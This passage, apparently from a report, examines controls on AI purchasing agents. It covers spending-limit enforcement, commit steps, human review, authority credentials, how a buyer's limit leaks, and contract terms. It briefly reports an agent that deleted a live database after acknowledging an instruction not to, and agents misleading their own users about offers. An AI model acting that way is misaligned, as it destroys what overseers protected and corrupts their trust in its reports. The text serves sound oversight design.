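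A limit in a prompt can fail in most of the ways already described. The agent may lose the limit in a summary, follow a planted instruction instead, or work from an old figure. It may also disregard the limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent acknowledged an instruction not to touch a live database and then deleted the database. The software that carried out the agent's commands did not enforce the instruction.

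Hard enforcement has to check an acceptance before the agent sends it, because the acceptance commits the company all at once. The monitor in *Agent Contracts* adds up an agent's usage after each action. That works for usage that grows gradually, such as the number of calls to an outside service, but it is too late for an acceptance.

The company must also prevent the agent from making deals outside the program. If the agent has an email account, it can write "we accept $14,000", and the supplier may reasonably treat this as acceptance. The agent should therefore have no login, signing key or payment credential that would let it bind the company without the program. Firm offers need the same control, because the supplier can create a contract by accepting one. One solution is for the two companies to agree beforehand that nothing their agents write while bargaining is binding.

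The prompt is still useful for guiding the negotiation. An agent that doesn't know its limit may spend days on a deal that the program will then reject. But if the prompt states the limit, the agent might reveal it to the supplier. The company could put a target of $9,000 in the prompt and keep the $10,000 limit in the program.

A company may also believe that it has hard enforcement when it doesn't. *Bounded Loops* reports such a defect in its own software, where everything an operator could inspect was correct. Asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement would have revealed the defect. The server buyer could do this by removing the price check from a test copy of its program and running its usual tests. If they all still pass, none of them tests the limit.

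### The commit step

Reid and colleagues recommend that a company check an agent's authority at every privileged action, that both agents state the terms before they commit, and that deals have a clearance period before they become final. Together with a budget reservation and a rule on approvals, these controls give the following sequence, which the buyer's program runs once the agents have reached a deal:

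1. Re-read the current mandate. The program fetches the limits from the company's own system, not from the agent's notes, and checks the proposed deal against them.
2. Reserve the budget. The program sets aside the full cost so that no other agent can spend the money.
3. Have both agents state the agreed terms. Each fills in the same form, with fields for the item, quantity, total price, delivery and any other obligations.
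4. Compare the statements. If any field differs, the program stops the deal and releases the money.
5. Obtain approval if the mandate requires it. The reviewer sees the matching terms and the reason for the review.
6. Send the acceptance. Only the program can do this.
7. Hold the deal for a clearance period. Until the period ends, a person at either company can cancel.

If the program had re-read the mandate, it would have found the new $10,000 limit and refused the $14,000 server purchase. Comparing the statements would not have helped, because both agents agreed on $14,000. A reviewer might have caught the problem, but only if they knew about the new limit.

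If the manager had noticed her mistake only after the agents closed the deal, the deal would have passed the mandate check under the old $20,000 limit. The clearance period would then have been her last chance to cancel without the supplier's consent. She would also need the clearance period, or an attentive reviewer, if the agent bought servers that were permitted but didn't fit the company's racks.

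A manager could also lower the limit while the deal waits for a reviewer, which is the gap Santos-Grueiro found in LangChain's approval feature. The program therefore has to check the mandate again immediately before sending the acceptance. A simple method is to number each version of the mandate and refuse to send if the number has changed.

The program also has to check the document that will bind the company, not the agent's description of it. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' payments and takes the facts of a purchase only from the authenticated checkout, the record of what the buyer is about to pay for. If somebody submits a signed checkout for $200 with separate data giving the price as $1, the system rejects the payment. The server buyer's program should likewise read the total from the contract.

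*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) applies a similar idea to signatures. Before the agent starts work, its operator registers a digital fingerprint of the document to be signed, and the system refuses to sign anything else. The operator must therefore know the text in advance, which is impossible in a negotiation. But a company could register the fingerprint when the reviewer approves the final terms, so neither agent could substitute another version before signing.

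Comparing the statements is worthwhile only if each agent fills in the form from its own record. If the buyer's agent copies the supplier's form, the two will always match. The companies can avoid this by having both agents submit their forms before either sees the other's. The comparison would then catch an agent that had agreed to buy eight servers and was about to order ten. It can't catch a difference in meaning, such as the one over "deadline".

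### One budget for many negotiations

Reserving the budget matters most when a company runs many negotiations at once. Suppose it runs 25 copies of its agent, each with a limit of $10,000. If each copy checks only its own deal, together they can commit the company to $250,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. If the company wanted only one set of servers and used the 25 copies to find the best price, it could end up $240,000 over budget.

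The company needs a central ledger that checks the remaining budget and reserves the money in a single operation, so that two agents can't commit the same money. Telling each agent to check the budget first isn't enough, because two agents can both see $10,000 before either has spent it. *TrustBound* includes such a ledger. If the first agent to finish reserved $9,400 for its deal, only $600 would remain and the other 24 could not close theirs.

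When to reserve the money depends on what the company is buying. In *TrustBound*, a coordinator reserves each task's allowance before work starts. This suits 25 separate purchases because it guarantees each agent the money to pay. It doesn't suit 25 agents negotiating to buy the same servers, because an equal split of the $10,000 would give each agent $400, too little to buy them. In that case, the company should reserve the money at the commit step and accept that 24 negotiations will end without a purchase.

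The company also has to be careful about releasing reserved money. Suppose the program sends an acceptance for $9,400 and the connection fails before the supplier replies. The supplier may have received the message, so if the program returns the money to the budget, another agent could buy a second set of servers. In *TrustBound*'s example, a $300 allowance claimed from a $500 travel budget stays reserved even after the coordinator withdraws it, because the agent may already have spent the money. The system can't free it automatically later, so in practice somebody would have to find out whether it was spent.

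### When a person should approve the deal

Under Singapore's guidance, companies should decide which actions need human approval. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's (MDDI) January 2026 announcement of the first version, listed approval at significant checkpoints among the main recommendations. The current version, published in May and updated in June, suggests checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA adds that users could set their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

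IMDA also includes entering into a contract or sale among its examples of actions that may be hard to reverse. Reviewing every purchase for this reason would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so a company has to decide which deals are worth a reviewer's time.

A second illustrative calculation gives a rough threshold for when a deal is worth reviewing. Suppose a review costs $15, reviewers catch every unauthorised deal, 0.5% of deals are unauthorised, and the company loses 30% of the value of each one that goes through. A review then saves an average of 0.15% of the deal's value (0.5% × 30%), so it pays for itself on deals above $10,000 ($15 ÷ 0.15%). For a $14,000 purchase, the average saving is $21.

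If reviewers catch only half of the unauthorised deals and the other figures stay the same, the saving falls to 0.075% and the threshold rises to $20,000. Reviewing a $14,000 purchase would then save $10.50 on average and cost $15.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and it should include only the unauthorised deals that the automatic checks miss. A program can compare $14,000 with a $10,000 limit at almost no cost, so there is little point in paying a person to do it. The threshold should also apply to the combined value of related orders. Otherwise, an agent could avoid a $10,000 threshold by placing two $7,000 orders, even if nobody intended it to.

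Limits can depend on more than value. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. *Mandato* has equivalent settings for each permitted tool: automatic, confirmed by a person, or forbidden. The server buyer could let its agent place repeat orders on standard terms, require approval for new terms, and forbid the agent from agreeing to exclusivity.

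Some companies set a new limit for each job instead of a permanent threshold. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, whose human resources director authorises each monthly run. The authorisation caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything outside it. Setting the limit is easier for payroll than for purchasing, because a company knows roughly what its salaries will cost. A server buyer could base the limit on a recent quote, for example by adding 10% to a $9,000 quote for a limit of $9,900.

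### Delay, inattentive reviewers and unsold stock

Reid and colleagues accept that human review makes a system slower and harder to scale. Two agents might reach a deal in 90 seconds and then wait three hours for a manager to leave a meeting, by which time the supplier's offer may have expired. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. This is the safe choice for a company worried about unauthorised deals, but the company will sometimes miss a good purchase.

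Reviewers may also approve deals without reading them. The current version of IMDA's framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Very fast responses are a warning sign, but the rejection rate is hard to interpret when bad deals are rare. If 0.5% of deals are unauthorised, a perfect reviewer rejects only one in 200, which is close to the rate for a reviewer who approves everything.

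Reid and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to put known bad deals into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a company plants 20 and its reviewers catch 10, it has a rough catch rate of 50% to use in the calculation above. The company must make sure no planted deal can reach a real supplier. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload. If there are too many requests, the company should slow the process down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

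IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of giving the reviewer long logs. For high-risk actions, companies can also require a written justification. Agents in Pan and colleagues' games sometimes misled their own users about the other side's offer, so a short summary is risky if the agent writes it. The program should instead take the figures directly from the two matching forms and flag anything unusual, such as a new supplier or warranty text that the lawyers haven't read.

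A clearance period shifts some of the cost to the supplier, which has to keep the servers off the market for a customer who might cancel. If prices fall in the meantime, the buyer can cancel and order more cheaply elsewhere. A supplier with scarce stock may therefore refuse the arrangement or charge for it. It might also agree to the clearance period but not to hold the stock, and the buyer could then confirm the order after the servers have been sold to someone else.

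The companies could limit these costs by keeping the clearance period to a few hours, using it only for large deals, and charging a small cancellation fee. If the supplier won't agree to a clearance period, the buyer can instead delay its own acceptance while a manager reviews the terms. The buyer can still decline the deal during that time, but the supplier can also sell the servers to another customer.

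## Showing and checking an agent's authority

A buyer's checks on its agent run inside the buyer's own systems, where the server supplier can't see them. To know whether the agent may agree to a deal, the supplier needs evidence it can check itself. The buyer could provide a signed statement of the agent's limits, but this would also show the supplier the highest price the agent may accept.

### Three separate questions

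Before relying on a deal, the supplier needs to know which company the agent is acting for, what that company has allowed it to agree to, and whether the company wanted this deal. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls these identity, authority and intent. In ordinary online shopping, a buyer rarely has one without the others, because the same person usually logs in, chooses the goods and pays.

Identity is the easiest to prove. If the buyer's agent signs its messages with the buyer's key, the supplier can be fairly sure where they came from. But the signature would be valid whether the agent accepted a price of $9,000 or $14,000, so it doesn't show that the agent had authority to accept. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, lists several ways an agent can produce a valid signature without authority. The manager behind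 the agent may have lost her own authority, the company may have spent its budget elsewhere, or the details of the transaction may differ from those a person approved. The same problem arises without AI agents when two managers approve a payment on screen and the company then transmits a different file.

Proof of an agent's authority doesn't show that the buyer wanted a particular purchase either. In Mondaq's example, an office tells its agent to reorder the usual printer toner. It is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending threshold and follows the substitution rule, but the office disputes it. Similarly, permission to buy eight servers for up to $10,000 covers servers that don't fit the buyer's racks.

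The supplier usually does not need proof of intent, because a deal within the agent's authority binds the buyer even if the buyer regrets it. The supplier has more reason to ask for proof of authority, particularly if the order is unusually large or comes from a new customer.

### Inside an authority credential

An authority credential is a signed, machine-readable statement of whom an agent acts for and what it may agree to. The buyer signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the buyer signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

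A buyer could issue its purchasing agent a credential containing the buyer's legal name and registration number, the agent's public key, the goods it may buy, an expiry time, and a web address where suppliers can check whether the buyer has withdrawn the credential. The credential should also distinguish between kinds of authority. A March 2026 article on Mondaq separates permission to browse, compare, negotiate, spend, accept terms, renew and substitute. The buyer could therefore let its agent negotiate terms but not accept them.

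The agent must not have access to the key that signs the credential, or it could write itself a wider one. The supplier's software would then check the following:

1. The issuer. The public key really belongs to the buyer, according to somebody the supplier trusts.
2. The signature. It matches the key and the text.
3. The holder. The agent can sign a fresh random number with its own key, so it isn't using a copy of somebody else's credential.
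4. Expiry. The credential is still in date.
5. Revocation. The buyer has not withdrawn it early.
6. Scope. The proposed deal is within every stated limit, and the software understands all of them.
7. The transaction. The buyer's final approval covers these exact terms and nobody has used it before.

The first check is the hardest to automate, because a fraudster can create a key and sign a valid credential in any company's name. An outside body has to confirm whose key it is, or the supplier has to get the key directly from the buyer.

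In the server purchase, if Monday's credential had included the $20,000 limit, it would still have looked valid after the manager cut the limit to $10,000. The supplier would have learned of the cut only if the buyer had revoked the credential and the supplier had checked it again just before closing the deal. A supplier that checks only when the talks begin makes the same mistake as the buyer's agent.

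Checking with the buyer each time takes a moment and fails if the buyer's service is down. A supplier could instead keep a copy of the list of revoked credentials, but a copy updated daily can be up to a day out of date. In ChainIT's design, the risk of the transaction determines whether a recent copy is enough or the system must check live. Another option is to issue credentials that expire after a few minutes, so the agent must keep fetching new ones. This also protects the buyer against suppliers that never check for revocation.

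Even a current credential can cover many different deals, so the last check needs a separate approval. The buyer can sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the final deal, which makes the approval valid only for that deal. Blackburn and colleagues also make the approval single-use, so nobody can present it twice to collect two payments.

A supplier still can't check the buyer's total spending, because it can't see the credentials that the buyer's agents have shown to other suppliers. Only the buyer can enforce a limit on that total, using its own ledger.

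### What the existing designs can express

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies communicate. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, skills and connection details, and may include its provider and a signature. Google Cloud lists similar fields. Neither list has a field for spending limits or the kinds of contract the agent may make. A card might list "buying servers" as a skill, but this would describe the agent's abilities without showing what its company has allowed it to do.

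A signature on the card mainly protects against tampering. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, warns that somebody who substitutes a false card could redirect messages to another host or remove a login requirement. Signing and checking are both optional. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the checking software puts the card into a standard format, fetches a public key and verifies the signature. The signature can include the key's address, so a careful supplier also has to confirm that the address belongs to the right company. Otherwise a forger could supply both the card and the key.

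The early A2A specification relied on ordinary web security to establish identity. A web certificate can prove that the supplier has reached the buyer's server, but not that an agent there is authorised to spend $14,000.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, comes much closer to an authority credential. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an "open" mandate, which contains the agent's public key and constraints on its purchases and payments. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The user signs on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, which might misrepresent what the user is approving.

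When the agent finds something to buy, the seller sends it a signed checkout listing the purchase. The agent signs a "closed" mandate that includes the checkout's hash, and presents both mandates. Ordinary code at the seller then checks the purchase against the user's constraints. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, puts the seller's signed checkout inside the mandate. The buyer's signature then covers the seller's too, so neither side can later claim to have signed a different price.

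A company using AP2 would still have to fill some gaps. AP2 mandates come from a "user", so the server supplier would need other evidence that this user may commit the buyer. A limit on maintenance contracts might need a new type of constraint, which the supplier's software would have to be able to evaluate. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. AP2's documentation now points to plans by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, to develop standards for trusted agent interactions.

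The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) could help show that a user represents a company. It is a signed digital version of the 20-character code that identifies a company in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees these codes and approves the vLEI issuers, which check a company before giving it a credential. Further credentials can identify people who hold roles at the company. The standard role credentials contain a person's name and role but have no fields for an agent's price limit or permitted terms. The buyer would need to add another credential that connects its purchasing manager to her agent.

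*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes a way for third parties to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. The proposal builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let a person give an app access to their calendar. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated. The tokens can carry detailed permissions, but the delegation starts with a human user, so a company must still show that the user is authorised to act for it.

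| Design | What it can express | Who vouches for it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's provider, skills and address | Whoever signs the card, if anyone does | Version 1.0 |
| AP2 mandate | Limits on a purchase and payment, tied to one checkout | The user, or an agent provider on a trusted list | Version 0.2 |
| vLEI | A company, and a person's role in it | An issuer approved by GLEIF | In operation |
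| Delegation tokens | The user, the agent and its permissions | The user and the user's identity provider | Research proposal |

The supplier cannot answer all of its questions with any single design in the table, but the designs can be used together. A vLEI could identify the buyer and its purchasing manager, the manager could sign a mandate for the agent, and A2A could carry the messages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually help companies combine such pieces. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a project on identifying AI agents and authorising their actions, and asked for comments. The paper doesn't give companies a standard to follow. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure.

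### The MACH Alliance test

In August 2026 the MACH Alliance, an industry association for modular business software, published *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's*, a report on its own test of a buyer's agent negotiating with four suppliers' agents. The buyer is an invented retailer, Meridian Crossing, that needs 100 tents. Its agent may pay up to $94 per tent and must keep that limit secret.

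The buyer's agent finds four suppliers in a directory and checks their credentials before messaging any of them. For each supplier, it checks whether the identifier leads to a real key, whether a trusted issuer signed the credentials, and whether one of the credentials allows the supplier's agent to commit the company. Three suppliers pass. The fourth, RidgeLine, has the best prices in the directory, but its credentials fail, so the buyer's agent never contacts it.

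The buyer also checks each supplier's web address against an approved list. Suppliers write their own directory entries, so a dishonest supplier could list an address inside the buyer's network and cause the buyer's software to connect to it. A valid signature would not prevent this, because it only proves who wrote the entry.

RidgeLine's failure is weak evidence about real fraud, because the same team built the buyer and the suppliers and deliberately gave RidgeLine bad credentials. A fraudster using a real supplier's stolen key would be harder to catch, as would an honest supplier's agent that had valid credentials but made promises beyond its mandate. The credential that the MACH Alliance describes shows that an agent may commit its employer, but not that it may make a particular promise, such as delivery in two days.

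The rest of the test is more informative about keeping limits secret. The buyer's agent explains its offers in ordinary language, so it can reveal a private figure in an explanation. The team wrote an automatic check that blocks a new version of the software if a private figure appears in an outgoing message or in the model's instructions. A simple text search was not enough, because one figure appeared as "9.168k" and the model once wrote it in the wide digits used in East Asian typesetting.

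An agent can also give away its limit without writing it down. Before the team added a competitive supplier, the buyer had no alternative to mention and paid an average of $91.88, including the full $94 in three of 20 runs. In a later version, the suppliers had no reason to walk away, so the buyer could keep pushing, and five identical runs all ended at exactly the supplier's lowest price.

The team gave the suppliers private circumstances, such as another interested customer, so they sometimes had a reason to refuse. It also stopped the buyer from accepting any offer until every supplier had given a final answer. In the standard run, Cascade's offer of $91.68 beat Summit's offer of $92.24. Without that rule, the order would have gone to whichever supplier replied first.

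### How a yes or no reveals a limit

Suppose the server supplier would sell for as little as $8,500 and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle around $9,250. If the supplier sees the $10,000 limit in a credential, it can refuse to go lower, and the buyer may pay $750 more.

The buyer might try to avoid this by leaving the figure out and letting suppliers ask whether the agent may agree to a particular price. But the supplier can ask more than once. If it knows that the limit is a multiple of $100 and no more than $20,000, there are 200 possibilities. Each answer can rule out about half of them, so eight questions are enough:

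| "May you agree to…" | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $10,100? | No | $100 to $10,000 |
| $5,100? | Yes | $5,100 to $10,000 |
| $7,600? | Yes | $7,600 to $10,000 |
| $8,900? | Yes | $8,900 to $10,000 |
| $9,500? | Yes | $9,500 to $10,000 |
| $9,800? | Yes | $9,800 to $10,000 |
| $9,900? | Yes | $9,900 or $10,000 |
| $10,000? | Yes | $10,000 |

Setting a more precise limit does little to stop the supplier from finding it. A limit in whole dollars could be any of 20,000 amounts, but the supplier needs only 15 questions to find the right one, and software can ask them in seconds.

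Advanced cryptography doesn't solve this either. With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer could prove that a price is below its limit without revealing the limit. But the supplier would still learn whether each price it asked about was below the limit, and could narrow down the limit by asking about more prices. A marketplace that held the limit and answered for the buyer would have the same problem.

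### Keeping the limit private

The buyer could refuse to answer unless the supplier makes a firm offer. A yes would then create a contract, so a supplier that asked about $5,100 would have sold its servers at that price. This makes the search in the table too expensive.

However, the supplier can start high and work down, because a refusal does it no harm. If it starts at $20,000 and drops by $100 each time, its 101st offer will be $10,000. An agent that accepts any price within its authority will take that offer, revealing its exact limit. With steps of $500, the supplier would need only 21 offers. The buyer can cap the number of offers, but it should also let its agent refuse prices that the agent has authority to accept. If the agent sometimes rejects $9,800 as too expensive, a refusal reveals much less about the limit.

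Alternatively, the buyer can refuse to answer questions about authority during the talks and sign an approval only for the final deal. Suppose the agents settle on $9,400. The buyer's program checks the deal against the private limit and signs those exact terms. The supplier learns that the limit is at least $9,400, but only once the price is fixed. It could use this in the next negotiation, though it would have learned the same from any completed sale.

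A refusal at this stage can still leak information. If the agents settle on $10,300 and the program refuses, the supplier may guess that the price was too high and try $10,200. The buyer should give no reason for a refusal and allow only a few attempts per negotiation. Response times can also reveal a limit. In the MACH Alliance's design, the agent accepts offers inside its mandate on its own and refers others to a person. A supplier that gets an instant reply at $9,900 and waits three hours at $10,100 can guess where the limit is. Sending every approval after the same delay would hide this difference but slow down easy deals.

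AP2 also reduces the leak by limiting who sees what. Its specification requires the agent to reveal only the constraints needed to check the purchase. The seller checks the mandate for the goods, while the company that holds the user's payment details checks the mandate for the payment. A price limit in the payment mandate might therefore never reach the seller. But one company may perform several of these roles, and a seller that also checks payments could see the limit.

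The buyer could instead put a false limit of $20,000 in the credential and keep the real limit of $10,000 private. This is dangerous because the supplier could then rely on the buyer's signed statement that its agent may spend $20,000.

Signing only the final deal is probably the best choice for most negotiated purchases. A public limit is better for routine orders at list prices, where the supplier has little room to exploit it.

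### What a stated limit does to the supplier's claim

If the credential includes the $10,000 limit, the supplier will struggle to argue that the agent had apparent authority to spend $14,000, because the buyer had stated the limit. The result should be similar if a court treats the agent as the buyer's tool, because a reasonable supplier would see that the acceptance exceeded that limit.

Saying that no person at the supplier read the credential is a poor excuse if the supplier's software received a clear limit in an agreed format. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a company can receive an electronic record even if no individual knows about it. But receiving a record is not the same as understanding it, so the buyer has a weaker argument if it put the limit in a field that the supplier's software didn't support.

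The same evidence can count against the buyer. If its agent's credential still shows a $20,000 limit after the manager has lowered it, the supplier can point to a current, signed statement that covers the $14,000 deal. In US agency law, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, for as long as the other side reasonably believes the agent still has actual authority. Revoking the credential helps the buyer only if a reasonable supplier would have checked whether it was still valid. The buyer should therefore include in the credential an address where suppliers can check its status, and tell them that they must do so before closing a deal.

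Vague permissions in a credential can also lead to disputes. The commentary on Mondaq gives the example of permission to spend $500 on office supplies, which doesn't settle whether the agent may change brands, pay for faster shipping or take out a subscription. The commentary argues that recorded permissions are useful evidence of legal authority but can't replace it, since a court would also consider what the company told the other side and how much discretion it gave the agent.

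The buyer can keep its $10,000 limit secret and still gain legal protection by stating a limit on the agent's authority that contains no price. The credential could allow the agent to negotiate but not to accept, and specify that the buyer is bound only when it signs the final terms. A supplier that relied on the agent's message "we accept $14,000" would then be relying on a power that the buyer had expressly withheld.

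This protection depends on the buyer following its own rule. If it pays for ten orders it never signed, the supplier can argue that the rule no longer applied. The buyer must also give the notice itself, in a signed credential or directly to the supplier. If only its agent mentions the rule, midway through a long negotiation, the companies may dispute whether the supplier received the notice.

### When a company refuses to deal with agents

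All of these checks assume that the agent identifies itself and that the other company is willing to deal with it. Neither was true in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch, and again afterwards, that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have identified the assistant and allowed Amazon to block it.

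Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. A Mondaq article from that month concluded that a customer's permission could not override a shop's ban.

That conclusion is now out of date. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The hacking laws apply to a person who "accesses" a computer. The court held that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

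The ruling fits the idea that software's actions count as those of whoever uses it, but it is a weak precedent for contracts. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant in other ways. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service that its users accept.

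Amazon then turned to those terms. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Shoppers saw a message that unauthorised agents breach Amazon's Conditions of Use, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords.

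On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

For the server buyer, the terms of service matter more than the hacking laws. Suppose a supplier's terms ban AI agents, and the buyer's agent places a $14,000 order through an employee's account without identifying itself. The supplier could probably cancel the order or close the account, depending on its terms. If the supplier wanted to keep the sale, the buyer would find it hard to use the ban to get out of the order, because the ban was there to protect the supplier. The buyer would also have hidden its use of an agent, and the supplier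 might have asked about the agent's limits if it had known.

A blanket ban can also hurt the supplier, because developers have a reason to disguise their agents if the supplier blocks only those that identify themselves. The supplier may then still receive orders from agents, but without credentials or any way to check their authority. It could instead admit agents that present valid credentials and require a person to place every other order, although it would still need a way to detect agents that pretend to be people.

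## Agreeing the rules of automated dealing in advance

Companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can set their own rules for these disputes instead of relying on the general law. Before their agents negotiate, people at both companies can sign a framework agreement, a contract that governs the agents' later deals. It can specify which agents may take part, when a deal becomes binding, and who pays when an agent exceeds a limit that the other side couldn't see.

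### Trading partner agreements

Companies made similar contracts long before language models existed. Those that exchange orders by electronic data interchange (EDI) usually sign a trading partner agreement first. Early templates for these agreements include the American Bar Association's *Legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1989) and the European Model EDI Agreement, which appears in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994*.

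Under the European model, the companies list their message standards, codes and time limits in a technical annex. They give up the right to contest a contract solely because they made it by EDI. A contract forms when the acceptance reaches the computer system of the company that made the offer. If the sender of an order asks for an acknowledgement, the receiver must check the order and acknowledge it within one business day and before acting on it. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender can notify the receiver and treat the order as void.

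These rules would also work for AI agents. If a connection failed during an acceptance and left the buyer's money reserved, the acknowledgement rule would let the buyer cancel the message and release the money once the deadline for an acknowledgement had passed.

But EDI avoids disputes mainly by fixing what a message can mean. Odette International's *Model EDI Agreement* (2010), written for the car industry, defines an EDI message as one that a computer can process "automatically and unambiguously". An EDI order might contain the wrong quantity, but it can't contain a maintenance contract if the format has no code for one. Agents that bargain in free text can add any term. An acknowledgement shows only that the receiver's software could read the message, not that the sender's agent had authority to send it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the European model doesn't govern their obligations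 under the deals themselves, so it has no rule on who bears the loss from an order that nobody wanted.

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules for legislatures and companies, is trying to write rules for automated dealing, together with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that two companies can add to a framework agreement. It is a working draft (version 7, dated 28 May 2026) that the institute has not adopted, and no later version appears to be public. The project will also cover consumer contracts and runs until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. A separate expert group, at work since July 2026, will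 help the European Commission develop its own model terms for AI contracting.

The companies first decide which systems are eligible. They can list particular systems, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or allow any system suitable for making or performing contracts. A list is precise but goes out of date when a model is replaced. A functional requirement can be more useful. For example, a contract requiring every agent to re-read its limits immediately before accepting a deal would have excluded the server buyer's agent.

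The draft gives three possible consequences for using an ineligible system:

- The framework agreement doesn't cover what the system did, so the general law applies.
- The company that used it has breached the agreement.
- The company bears the legal effects anyway and must compensate the other side for any loss. The parties can add that it may not plead an unexpected outcome.

Under the last version, the server buyer would lose the defence it most needed and would have to honour the $14,000 purchase.

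Each company must also set up its agent to match the contract's parameters, and warrants that it has done so. The draft leaves the parties to choose those parameters. They could borrow from Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), which recommends an "Agent Scope" schedule for contracts between companies and the providers of their agents. The schedule lists what an agent may do, which systems it may access, and when a person must approve an action. A framework agreement for servers could add a maximum order value and a ban on exclusivity terms.

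Both companies then promise not to contest a deal solely because no authorised person supervised it. This promise gives them by contract much of what Article 5 of the Model Law would give them by statute. They can still contest a deal on other grounds, such as mistake.

### Three tests for an unexpected outcome

Under the draft's attribution term, a company bears the legal effects of what its eligible system does. The parties can make an exception for unexpected outcomes, although Article 7 of the Model Law doesn't allow a court to refuse attribution merely because an outcome was unexpected. The scope of the exception depends on what counts as unexpected, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that there is no common understanding of this. A broad definition includes malfunctions, errors of any kind and interference by outsiders. The narrowest covers only surprises that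 come from a system's ability to learn, which would exclude the server purchase, because a badly designed check caused it.

The draft offers three definitions. One compares the action with the parameters or purposes in the contract, another with what the parties could reasonably have expected, and the third with the parameters or objectives that the user set for its own system. Suppose the framework agreement allows server orders of up to $50,000, and the buyer privately sets a lower limit. The definitions would treat a $14,000 order as follows:

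| Test | Buyer's limit cut to $10,000, normal price | Buyer's limit still $20,000, normal price | Buyer's limit still $20,000, servers worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract parameters | Not unexpected | Not unexpected | Not unexpected |
| Reasonable expectation | Probably not unexpected | Probably not unexpected | Probably unexpected |
| User's own settings | Unexpected | Not unexpected | Not unexpected |

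Under the contract test, the buyer's private limit is irrelevant, because the $14,000 order is well below $50,000. The buyer could protect itself by putting $10,000 in the contract, but the supplier would then know its limit. As a compromise, a contract maximum of $12,000 would exclude the order without revealing the exact limit. The buyer might still have to pay something, because using an agent with a $20,000 limit would arguably breach the duty to match the contract's parameters. If the supplier lost $1,500 by reselling the servers, it could claim that amount even though the sale did not bind the buyer.

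The buyer could argue under the expectation test that nobody expects an agent to ignore its limit. But the draft refers to what "the parties" could reasonably expect, and the supplier saw only an ordinary order at an ordinary price. The buyer would have a better case if its last 30 orders had all been below $5,000.

Only the settings test helps the buyer in the original example, and the supplier could still object on two grounds. It could say that the agent followed the setting it had, since the agent never read the new limit. It could also argue that the user didn't choose the new limit "in accordance with this contract", as the test requires. If settings have to match the contract's parameters exactly, a $10,000 limit doesn't qualify when the contract allows $50,000. Companies that choose this test should therefore state that either side may set tighter limits than the contract does, and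 that a new limit counts as soon as somebody records it.

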